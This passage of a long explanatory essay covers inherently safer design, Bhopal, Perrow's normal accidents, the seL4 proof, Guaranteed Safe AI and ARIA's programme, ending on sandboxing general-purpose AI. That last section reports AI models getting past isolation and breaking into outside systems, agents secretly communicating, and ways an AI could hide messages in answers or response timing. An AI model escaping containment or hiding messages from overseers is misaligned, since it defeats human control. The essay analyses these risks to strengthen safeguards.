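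Uniform behaviour can be hardest for people with disabilities. If a station replaces its ticket clerk with a touchscreen, 98 of every 100 passengers might save 20 seconds each, while two who can't see or reach the screen wait ten minutes for help. The 98 save about 33 minutes in total and the other two lose 20, so the average improves even though two people are much worse off. Andrew Ng's proposal that pedestrians adapt to self-driving cars has the same problem, because someone who walks unsteadily may be unable to move as the software expects. Standards can also help people with disabilities. When platforms and train floors are the same height, for instance, a wheelchair user can board without a ramp. Whether a standard helps or harms disabled people depends largely on whether its designers took them into account.

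### Why a standard is hard to change

Companies that have adopted a standard may be unable to leave it one at a time. Suppose a new container length would save $30 a trip if everyone used it, but a company that switched alone would pay $200 a trip for special handling. Each company would then keep the old length, even if they would all prefer the new one.

Even if everyone switches to a new standard together, they have to pay to replace old equipment. Levinson's magazine article estimated that about 17 million containers were in use. At an assumed $3,000 each, replacing them would cost $51 billion, not counting new cranes or ships. A standard can therefore survive long after people have found its faults. Levinson writes that the process behind the container standards "can be faulted in almost every particular", but it still made international container shipping possible.

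Some changes avoid this difficulty because they don't alter the shared parts. Taller containers, for example, spread widely because their corner fittings still matched the existing cranes. Designers can make later changes cheaper by standardising only what different owners' equipment has to share, such as the fittings.

### Do learning machines need less uniformity?

Machines that learn from examples can cope with more variety than a 1959 crane or tomato harvester. Waymo's robotaxis had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the company estimated for human drivers, on streets that nobody had rebuilt for them. This is good evidence that a machine doesn't need a special road. But Waymo maps the streets first, and lane markings, traffic lights and driving rules had already made them fairly uniform. When a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, some of the cars got stuck.

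Better perception also can't replace every function of a standard. A robot might learn to recognise and lift any box, but a weak box would still collapse at the bottom of a stack. By contrast, a robot that could pick tomatoes gently and judge their ripeness would remove much of the reason for breeding tougher tomatoes.

Whether standardisation is still worthwhile depends partly on volume. Suppose a learning robot handles 98 per cent of unfamiliar objects correctly, and standard trays raise this to 99.9 per cent. In a warehouse that moves 1,000 objects an hour, the trays reduce failures from 20 an hour to one. In a laboratory that handles 20 objects a day, the robot fails about once every two and a half days without trays, and tolerating those failures may be cheaper than designing a tray for each new experiment.

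A success rate in tests is not enough for a guarantee, because the robot may later meet objects unlike those tested. The owner would have to specify the sizes, weights and materials of the objects allowed, and keep all others out. The permitted range could be much wider than for a container crane, but suppliers would still have to keep to it.

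## Does a simpler system make accidents easier to foresee?

Standard containers reduce the variety of things a crane has to handle. Designers can also reduce the number of things that can go wrong by leaving dangerous materials and unnecessary equipment out of a system. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued for this in a 1977 lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak", which was published the next year.

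Chemical engineers usually identified a plant's hazards and then added equipment to control them. In 1974 an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz explains that the disaster drew attention to how much hot, flammable liquid such plants held. The process turned only a little of its raw material into product on each pass, so most of the liquid had to go round again. A process that converts 5 per cent on each pass circulates 20 kg of material for every kilogram it converts. At 50 per cent, it circulates only 2 kg.

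### Removing a hazard or guarding against it

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses two villages to illustrate the difference between removing a hazard and guarding against it. A village behind a dike floods if the dike breaks, while a village on high ground has no dike to maintain. Engineers now usually list four ways to remove or reduce a hazard, and these closely match Kletz's.

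| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Use less | Run a slow reaction in a long, narrow tube instead of a large vessel |
| Substitute | Control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide, which can't overdose the water because any excess doesn't dissolve, instead of sulphuric acid |
| Moderate | Absorb nitroglycerine in an inert material, as Alfred Nobel did to make dynamite |
| Simplify | Put two valves side by side, so that two workers on different floors can't misunderstand each other |

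Guards also differ in how much has to go right for them to work. A wall around a storage tank contains a spill without any moving parts, but a sprinkler has to switch on, and a safety rule needs somebody to follow it. Kletz warns that even a guard with no moving parts is not the same as removing the hazard. Fire insulation, for instance, can fall off, or a maintenance worker can take it off and forget to put it back.

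Using less of a hazardous material also limits the harm an accident can do, even if nobody predicted the cause. A site that holds 200 kg of a poison can't release more than 200 kg, whether a pipe cracks, a worker makes a mistake or something unforeseen happens. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a US scientific review, lists this upper bound as one of the approach's advantages.

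### What the plant at Bhopal did not need to store

According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), the Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India first made methyl isocyanate (MIC), then reacted it with another chemical to produce carbaryl. MIC is a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. The plant kept a large stock of it between the two stages, though a plant can in principle use MIC as fast as it makes it. Kletz describes such stocks as "convenient but not essential to store".

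On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank and the MIC began to heat up. The National Research Council describes several protections the plant had against this.

| Protection | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Slow the reaction | Moved to another part of the plant |
| Scrubber | Neutralise the vapour | Not active, though it may have neutralised some vapour |
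| Flare tower | Burn the remaining vapour | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |
| Water curtain | React with gas that escaped | Too small for this release, and corroded |

More than 40 tons of MIC escaped into the poor neighbourhoods around the plant, including the shanty town next door, where nobody knew how many people lived. The National Research Council reports that the gas killed close to 3,800 people immediately. IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and mentions unofficial estimates above 16,000.

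Several layers of protection can provide less safety than they appear to if one cause can disable them all. At Bhopal, the same managers were responsible for the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare. If each system were out of service a tenth of the time, all three would be out together only one day in 1,000 if the outages were independent, but the figure could be closer to one day in ten if the same neglect disabled them all. Investigators identified poor maintenance and reduced staffing among the causes of the accident.

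Without the stock of MIC, the same neglect could have released much less. Kletz reports that a pipe 5 cm across could in theory carry 20,000 tonnes of material a year. A hundred metres of that pipe would hold about 200 litres, roughly a two-hundredth of what escaped at Bhopal. The plant would still have needed protections for its other chemicals, including the poison gas phosgene. After the disaster, many companies drastically reduced their stocks of MIC and similar materials.

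### Why some accidents may be unforeseeable

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that engineers can foresee every accident. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two properties he considered dangerous in combination. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly spreads to others, leaving operators little time to intervene.

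Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could foresee or prevent. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, and concluded that people should not build these systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

Such an accident doesn't require a broken part. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, they produced a brief, normal signal. The software's designers had been told that this signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so testing each separately would not have revealed the problem.

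Halving a system from 20 parts to 10 cuts the number of pairs in which a mismatch like this could occur from 190 to 45, a reduction of about three-quarters.

The number of combinations falls even faster. Twenty independent on/off factors, such as whether a valve is open, have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, while ten have 1,024. Working nonstop and spending a minute on each combination, an engineer would need about 17 hours for ten factors and about two years for twenty.

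A computer can easily check a million combinations, but checking every combination of 60 yes-or-no factors would take 36 years at a billion combinations a second. Better methods can avoid checking each combination separately. But no method, including a proof, can account for a factor that is missing from the model.

### Dividing a system so that people can analyse it

Designers can reduce the number of combinations to check without removing any parts. If 20 on/off factors form two groups of ten that can't affect each other, an engineer can check each group separately, which takes 2,048 cases instead of about a million. If both groups also depend on one shared on/off signal, the total rises to only 4,096.

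Aircraft designers use this idea when several functions share a computer. The operating system gives each function a *partition*, with its own memory and a fixed turn on the processor. For example, a fault in the maintenance log can't take memory or processor time from the brake software.

Fixed time slots do the same for messages. Suppose four devices take turns to send, for 5 milliseconds each. A message that just misses the start of its slot waits at most 20 milliseconds for the next one, however busy the other devices are. On a first-come, first-served network, the wait would depend on what the others were sending. But with fixed slots, a device with nothing to send still uses up its turn.

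### The proof of a small kernel

Partitions depend on the *kernel*, the part of the operating system with unlimited access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a kernel that they kept small enough to verify. They moved device drivers out of it and limited the points at which an outside event could interrupt it. Their proof shows that the kernel's code always follows a precise specification, even if other programs are faulty or malicious.

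The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, which took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof has 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them for work specific to this kernel. Ordinary use of the code had uncovered 16 defects before the main verification work began, which found another 144.

The work needed to change the kernel depended on how many other parts the change affected. One independent new feature took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove correct. Another change involved less than 5 per cent of the code but broke properties that much of the proof relied on. Proving the kernel correct again took about a year of one person's work, or 17 per cent of the original effort.

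The verified kernel still depends on restrictions and assumptions. A further proof, that programs in separate partitions can't pass information to each other, took about 51 person-months, according to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015). NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind the kernel, says this proof applies only if devices don't write directly to memory or send interrupts to partitions, and nobody changes the communication channels between partitions. The proof doesn't cover *timing channels*, through which a program can reveal information by how long it takes to do something.

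The seL4 project also lists its main proof's assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work, and so must about 1,200 lines of start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code. The project no longer has to trust the compiler on some types of processor, because a separate tool checks the compiler's output.

Keeping the kernel small also moved some complexity elsewhere. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the kernel and its proof. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to trust the software that allocates memory, but argue that engineers can verify it separately. This is a real gain if they do verify it. At the original rate, verifying ten million lines of code would take about 23,000 person-years, and possibly more if the extra code interacted heavily.

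### Safety equipment that causes accidents

Perrow argued that safety measures can make a system more complex and so cause new accidents. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues explain that adding a barrier creates a new chain of events that includes the barrier's own failure.

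Backup parts protect well against a random fault in one of them, but poorly against a mistake that affects them all. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off three newly fitted plugs.

Leveson and colleagues accept these criticisms of spare parts but reply that designers have other options, many of which make a system simpler. For example, according to Kletz, the reactor at Three Mile Island needed pumps to circulate water because it sat only slightly below the equipment that removed the heat, and steam could collect in loops of the pipes. In newer layouts, warm water rises naturally and can carry away up to 25 per cent of the heat the reactor makes at full power. After a shutdown, the reactor still makes about 6 per cent of its full-power heat, so no emergency pump has to start.

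### Complex organisations with good records

Other researchers rejected Perrow's pessimism. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed these organisations' good safety records to expertise, training, constant attention to possible failures, and backups for people and equipment.

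Leveson and colleagues reply that these systems are simpler than they seem. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor may stop a landing, and this is nearly always safe because few other aircraft are nearby. At busy airports, by contrast, some pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

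This reply explains convincingly why air traffic control is safe, but good organisation still matters. Bhopal had protections that might have reduced the gas release if managers had kept them working. The evidence from high-reliability organisations is hard to apply elsewhere, because the researchers picked organisations with good records. Other organisations may have followed the same practices and had accidents anyway.

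Leveson and colleagues also criticise Perrow's classification, which treats all the systems in an industry as equally complex. It puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous category, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems complex partly because he knew they had had accidents. These are good reasons not to use his classification to predict an industry's accident rate. But airliners might be safe because the industry has spent so much on safety, so their record doesn't show that complexity is harmless. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that more complex designs are harder to analyse.

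### When the hazard moves somewhere else

A smaller stock of chemicals can mean more deliveries. The National Research Council describes a plant that replaces a large tank with a small one and so switches from railway tank cars to trucks. A tank car holds roughly ten times as much as a truck, so replacing one car a week takes about 520 truck trips a year. Each truck would spill less in an accident, but there would be more trips, on public roads and through towns whose emergency services may know little about the chemical.

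The company therefore has to compare the risk over the whole route, including the risk to people who live along it. Making the chemical where the plant uses it, and only as fast as the plant needs it, avoids both the large tank and the trucks. Kletz calls his methods "aims, not panaceas", and this one may cost too much at an existing plant or create a different hazard.

### When a restriction really simplifies

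A restriction simplifies the analysis if it removes more possibilities than it adds. Suppose the safety of a robot depends on 20 on/off factors, ten of which describe where people are. A fence adds two factors, the gate and its interlock, but makes the ten factors about people irrelevant as long as both work. The engineer then has 12 factors to check, with 4,096 combinations. If the owner instead adds a warning light and an alarm, all 20 original factors remain, making 22 factors and 4,194,304 combinations. The light and alarm might prevent injuries, but they make the system harder to analyse.

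If the gate or interlock fails, the ten factors about people matter again, so somebody has to maintain both for as long as the robot can move, even when it isn't producing anything. The Bhopal plant was not making any MIC on the night of the disaster, but the MIC stored in its tank still needed refrigeration.

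## Where could AI with safety guarantees be deployed?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that highly capable AI systems should come with proofs of safety, as bridges and aircraft come with engineering calculations. They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance, because testers may miss problems that others find. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

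The proposal combines a world model and a safety specification with a *verifier*, a program that checks the AI's output against both and produces the guarantee. The AI can remain a black box, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code.

The world model is the demanding part. It has to include every future effect of the AI and its surroundings that matters to the specification, and overapproximate those effects where feasible. If the goods in a warehouse have to stay cold, for example, the model must include a door that lets in warm air but can leave out the colour of the walls.

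### From a theorem prover to the climate

The most restricted example is an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover, a program that checks formal mathematics. The agent is allowed only to add proven facts to a library. Its training covers only mathematics and computer science, so it would learn little about the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using such an agent to automate the verification of other systems.

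This environment is almost completely closed, because the prover's rules make up nearly the whole world model. The table lists some other examples that are far more open, with a judgement about who controls each setting.

| Task | What the world model has to cover | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | The rules of the prover | The developer |
| Translating computer code | Permitted inputs, and what an attacker can do | The developer controls the inputs but not the attackers |
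| Running a data centre | Separation between customers, and secured hardware | The owner |
| Screening orders for DNA | How molecules cause disease | The company controls its machine but not the biology |
| Helping in a home | Room layouts, tasks and the people present | The household, in part |
| Stabilising the climate | The climate under different interventions | Nobody |

Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write world models by hand where the environment is "known or controllable", such as for aircraft controllers. They doubt writing them by hand will work for an AI that deals directly with people, the economy or ecosystems. A computer would then have to learn or generate much of the model.

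### A backup that needs no intelligence

The proposal supplements the model with a runtime monitor, which looks for signs that the model is wrong, and a simple, trustworthy backup system, which takes over if the monitor finds any. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, describes a version of this design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The proof only has to show that the backup can still recover from whatever the AI does in the next few moments, not that the AI always acts safely.

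Suppose an AI controls the cooling in a warehouse for medicines that must stay at or below 8°C, and saves money by cooling when electricity is cheap. The warehouse warms by at most 0.1°C a minute. The backup turns the cooling on full and needs up to five minutes to stop the rise, so it can recover from any temperature up to 7.5°C. A monitor reads the thermometer every minute, and the backup takes over within a minute of any reading above 7.3°C. At most two minutes pass between the last reading at or below 7.3°C and the takeover, so the temperature is still no higher than 7.5°C when the backup starts. The proof depends on the thermometer, the backup and the rate of warming, but not on the AI's decisions, provided the AI can't override the backup.

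Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it stops or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a specification that is proven for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

If ε is one in 10,000 per hour, this lower bound is 99.8 per cent for a day but only about 42 per cent for a year. Renewing a one-day approval 365 times gives the same 42 per cent, unless people check the model against the warehouse at each renewal. Short approval periods therefore help mainly because they let people regularly find and correct errors.

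### The case against

Ammann was replying largely to Andrew Dickson, who argues that any such proof concerns a severely simplified picture of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the spacecraft would land, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software.

Dickson thinks a better model would not be enough, because a prover also needs detailed data on the world's initial state. He thinks predicting what a new virus would do to people requires simulating an entire body, molecule by molecule. He accepts that AI will help find proofs, but he thinks the hardest problems are in the earlier steps of modelling and specification. If only a superintelligent AI can solve those problems, its help will come too late.

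He also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defect or hidden back door. He doesn't expect anyone to prove that a DNA synthesiser is safe, that drones will never hurt anyone or that a chatbot will never misinform, so he has even less hope of a proof that people will keep control of an advanced AI.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, made a more general objection in a comment that Ammann quotes: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". A proof would require the system to measure the gaps in its model of the world perfectly, which he considers impossible. A household robot that has never encountered a ferret might confidently classify one as a cushion. Its monitor would then report nothing unusual, because the classification would be consistent with the robot's model.

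### Sound but not exact

Ammann replies that a model has to be sound, but it doesn't have to be exact. The warehouse model gives only an upper limit on how fast the temperature can rise, 0.1°C a minute, and doesn't predict the temperature at noon. That limit doesn't require knowing where each box stands.

She applies the same idea to viruses. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies. With made-up numbers of 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, one would have to model 90,000 pairs, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body. The check would miss a virus that gets in through several proteins acting together, though, if no single pair looks dangerous.

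Ammann considers the approach promising for managing electricity grids, supply chains and research processes, where the science is well understood and chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate. She considers it unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people by allowing for a set of possible behaviours. For a chatbot, that set would have to include almost anything a reader might do with an answer, so the verifier could approve hardly any answers.

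Ammann's reply meets Dickson's demand for exact models and complete data. It does less to answer Dietterich, because soundness is also a claim about the world, and somebody has to justify the figure of 0.1°C. A looser figure is easier to justify but leaves the AI less room to act. Ammann limits the proposal to well-understood domains, and so largely accepts that the most open settings are out of reach.

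Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a model good enough to find one harmful plan that works could still miss others, and a guarantee needs a model that misses none.

### Closing part of a supply chain

The warehouse owner could install a double entrance whose two doors can't open together, which would keep the 0.1°C figure for warming accurate however busy the staff are. If the owner instead measured the warming for a year, the result would hold only if the next year were similar. Changing the building reduces what the model has to cover, but only for the things the owner controls.

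A medicine's journey from factory to patient shows where that control ends. In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI to decide how much of a refrigerated medicine to order and where to send it. The company wants guarantees that no patient receives a dose that has been too warm and that no hospital runs out.

| Assumption | Who could enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse warms by at most 0.1°C a minute | The warehouse owner | Double doors and backup power |
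| No patient receives a dose that got warm after leaving the warehouse | The manufacturer and the hospitals | A temperature recorder in every box, and a pharmacy system that rejects flagged boxes |
| Stock records match the shelves | The warehouse owner | Scanners at every exit and regular counts |
| New supplies arrive within three weeks | The factory and the haulier, in part | Contracts and a second supplier |
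| Hospitals use at most 1,200 doses a week | Nobody | A larger stock can only soften the effect |
| Borders stay open to the medicine | Governments | Trade agreements, or stock on both sides |

The first two assumptions are enough for the guarantee about warm doses, and the businesses and hospitals in the chain can enforce both. The chain also has a safe state, because a pharmacist can always refuse a doubtful box.

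The guarantee against shortages also depends on the rest of the table, and refusing boxes makes a shortage more likely. At 1,200 doses a week, a stock of 3,600 lasts until new supplies arrive. If an epidemic raises demand to 3,000 a week, the stock lasts just over eight days. The company could overapproximate demand by planning for 3,000 a week, which would require another 5,400 doses, costing £270,000 at £50 each. A worse epidemic could still exhaust the stock.

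An automated laboratory divides in a similar way, since its owner controls the furnace but not what a supplier put in a bottle.

### Choosing places or rebuilding them

Proponents mostly choose settings that are already suitable and say little about rebuilding warehouses, hospitals or streets. The rebuilding they do propose starts with computers and the points where digital designs become physical objects. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing old, faulty software with verified versions, and building hardware that erases its secret keys if somebody tampers with it. They also want AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

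Ammann would go further and have synthesisers refuse any fragment that could help something enter human cells, unless an antibody can neutralise it. Dickson asks which machine a proof describes, and Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware could tie the proof to a particular machine.

These are boundaries in the full sense, because they make some events impossible. But a synthesiser that refuses an order protects the public only if the customer can't take the order to a laboratory whose machine accepts it. The measure therefore has to cover every synthesiser that could make the fragment, whereas the warehouse owner has to rebuild only one entrance.

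### What ARIA set out to do, and what changed

The largest test of these ideas described here is a British programme led by David "davidad" Dalrymple, to which the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million over four years. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so a saving of 1 per cent would be worth £70 million a year, more than the programme's entire budget.

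The plan changed because AI improved faster than the programme had expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency would stop investing in specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools, and would expand the tools themselves. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's revised thesis, says that this moved £18 million and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann is now the programme's director and Dalrymple its technical adviser.

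ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes. Its *Safeguarded AI* page explains that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The gatekeeper had depended on that hypothesis, because a gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't use an equally capable AI without one. The hypothesis was in effect an environment assumption about the whole world, which nobody could enforce.

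The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann justifies the choice partly by pointing to a US military research programme in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. In software, developers can also rebuild much of what surrounds a program. Still, Ammann warns in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that it remains hard to get a proof's specification and assumptions right for a real system.

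### What the supply-chain team has shown

According to ARIA's page, the SAILS application team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. It built a library of mathematical models of their processes and identified the most promising uses. It is now building and testing tools with industrial partners.

HASH's chief executive gives a similar account in *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026). He reports pilots in the chemical and pharmaceutical industries and says the company is excited about adding probabilistic proofs of safety to its platform. So the team has shown that experts can help turn a supply chain into a formal model, and that companies are interested enough to try the tools. It has not yet reported an AI running a supply chain under a guarantee. The evidence also comes from the funder and the company, both of which want the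 work to succeed.

The programme is due to end in 2027, and its main product, an open-source set of tools for modelling and proof, is still being built. ARIA has let the physical-application projects run to completion and may extend a few of them. If one of them produces a guarantee for a working site, it will matter whether the site had to change to make the guarantee possible.

### Changing the model when the world changes

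The alternative to closing an environment is to leave it open and keep revising the model. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) describes safety as continual redesign, in which people look for anomalies, near misses and departures from the operational design domain, and adapt the system in response.

Ammann's thesis proposes combining revision with proof. Many AI agents would work on copies of a world model at the same time. The software would recheck only what a change affected, and would accept the change only if it passed the required checks. One change to seL4 took a year to prove correct again, so frequent revision depends on AI greatly reducing the work needed for proofs.

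Some of the systems to verify would contain neural networks. For these, Ammann favours *neural certificates*, compact mathematical objects that an AI finds by training and a small trusted program then checks. A simple analogue is the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If we can show that the height keeps falling until the ball rests at the bottom, we know where the ball will end up without calculating its path.

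The world model behind a certificate may come from machine learning. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a black-box simulator trained on data near the bottom of their scale of world models, well below a model that human experts have fully audited. Ammann opposes handing all the modelling to AI, because its mistakes or hidden aims could enter the model. For fields such as climate science, she suggests the tools may have to check whether a model is consistent, which is weaker than checking whether it is correct.

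The warehouse shows how the two routes compare. Suppose a door seal wears out and the store begins to warm at up to 0.15°C a minute. A monitor would probably notice while the temperature was still around 5°C. The engineers could then revise the model so that the backup takes over above 6.95°C instead of 7.3°C. The medicines would stay safe, but the AI would have less room to save electricity. Alternatively, the owner could replace the seal and keep the old model.

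If the seal fails suddenly at 7.3°C, revising the model comes too late, because the next reading is 7.45°C and the store can reach 8.2°C even if the backup starts at once. To rule this out, the owner needs either a second door that keeps warming below 0.1°C a minute when one seal fails, or a model that allows for a broken seal from the start.

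## Can a capable general-purpose AI be kept in a closed environment?

The AI that cools the medicine warehouse can only change the settings of a cooling system. Companies also sell *general-purpose* AI, which can write software, search the web, summarise contracts and plan experiments. A developer can run such a system in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that limits what the system can reach, much as a cell limits a robot. But general-purpose AI differs from a robot arm or a train in four ways. It can search for gaps in its boundary, it produces information that people take outside, its developers know less about how it will behave, and customers mostly want to use it in open settings.

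### A boundary under search

An interlock switch fails from wear at the same rate whatever the robot is trying to do. People also bypass interlocks, but their habits change slowly enough that engineers can estimate how often this happens. An AI that tries many routes to a goal may try one that crosses the boundary of its environment. The chance that an environment assumption fails, which is one of the two terms in the earlier bound on harm, then depends partly on how capable the AI is.

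Flaws in software also don't appear at random like worn contacts. A flaw is there from the start, and what matters is whether anything finds it. Suppose each run of an AI has one chance in 10,000 of finding a particular flaw. Over 1,200 separate runs, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.9999<sup>1200</sup> ≈ 11%.

If the next model is ten times as likely to find the flaw in each run, the chance that at least one run gets out rises to 70 per cent, even though the boundary is unchanged. With the first model, we would expect 0.12 runs to get out if each works alone, but about 136 if every run can use what any one of them finds.

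In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into outside systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which its Claude models reached real computer systems from another organisation's test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. Both companies have since added layers of isolation and monitoring, and Anthropic asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

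Anthropic's models did not need to break out, so a routine check of the connection could have prevented those incidents. OpenAI's case is better evidence that a capable system can get past a boundary by searching for a way through. It also casts doubt on the assumption that each run is separate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

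How hard the agents pushed against the boundary also depended on the task. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Factory workers similarly bypass machine guards when they can't do a job with the guards working. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, and OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is impossible. Confirming that a solution exists works for tests, but in ordinary use nobody may know beforehand whether there is one.

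Testers can also measure how well a sandbox holds by telling the AI to try to escape. Anthropic recommends doing this under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the AI fails 3,000 times in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of escaping is below about one in 1,000 per attempt. That would still allow three escapes in the next 3,000 attempts, and the result applies only to that model, trying about as hard as it did in the test. Unlike a steel fence around a robot, a sandbox therefore needs a new rating when the software inside it improves. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, similarly calls for protections that stay effective as agents become more capable.

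A proven boundary avoids much of this difficulty. The seL4 proof holds even against malicious programs, so a more capable program gains nothing by searching the verified code for flaws, though it could still exploit the proof's assumptions. Ammann accepts a limit of this kind in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her proposal doesn't cover an AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, since such a system might find a way out that no current world model includes.

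A sandbox has a good safe state because a developer can pause a program safely, whereas a humanoid robot might fall over if paused. But somebody has to decide to pause the program. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the staff on duty decided to let the evaluation continue. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. As with a light curtain, faster machines need a faster response, and OpenAI aims to eventually shut such runs down automatically.

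### Answers leave the sandbox

Even a perfect sandbox has to let answers out, or nobody would have a reason to run the AI. An answer may persuade a reader to do something unwise, contain a harmful program that the reader installs, or carry a hidden message to another AI. Pausing the AI doesn't take back an answer that somebody has already read.

As a strict defence against hidden messages, Ammann proposes releasing an answer only with a proof that it is correct and unique. Suppose a customer asks for the prime factors of a 600-digit number, from smallest to largest. Only one list is correct, and a simple program can check it. The AI can only give that list or decline, and a choice between two options carries one *bit* of information, which leaves almost no room for a message.

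If *k* different answers would pass the check, the AI has *k* + 1 options, including declining, so its choice can carry up to

log₂(*k* + 1) bits.

A request for a good delivery route might have a million acceptable answers. The choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information, enough to spell a four-letter word. The customer could instead ask for the shortest route, with a rule for breaking ties, which makes the answer unique. But someone then has to prove that no other route is shorter, which is usually much harder than checking that one route is good enough. Ammann would also accept a weaker guarantee that limits the number of bits without reducing it to one.

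Even if each answer carried only one bit, a thousand answers could carry 125 characters of ordinary text, so people would also have to limit how many questions they ask. One commenter on Ammann's post points out that an AI could send information through how long it takes to answer. Releasing every answer after the same delay would prevent this, but easy questions would then take as long as hard ones.

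Few tasks have a unique answer. If the writer of a letter can choose between two equally good wordings at each of 100 places, there are about 10³⁰ acceptable letters. Most computer programs, designs and business plans also have many acceptable versions. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work would fit the restriction. Nobody in the discussion gives a figure. The fraction is probably small and made up mainly of calculations and precisely stated search problems.

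An answer can also be harmful even if it is the only correct one. Some encryption is secure only because nobody can find the prime factors of certain large numbers, so a list of those factors could let a customer read other people's messages. The proof limits what the AI can add to the answer, but people still have to decide which questions are safe to ask.

For other work, people have to inspect the AI's output. If a sandboxed AI writes 200 software changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 50 hours a day, or more than six full-time reviewers. The reviewers could still miss a carefully hidden flaw.

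### What people must know to build an envelope

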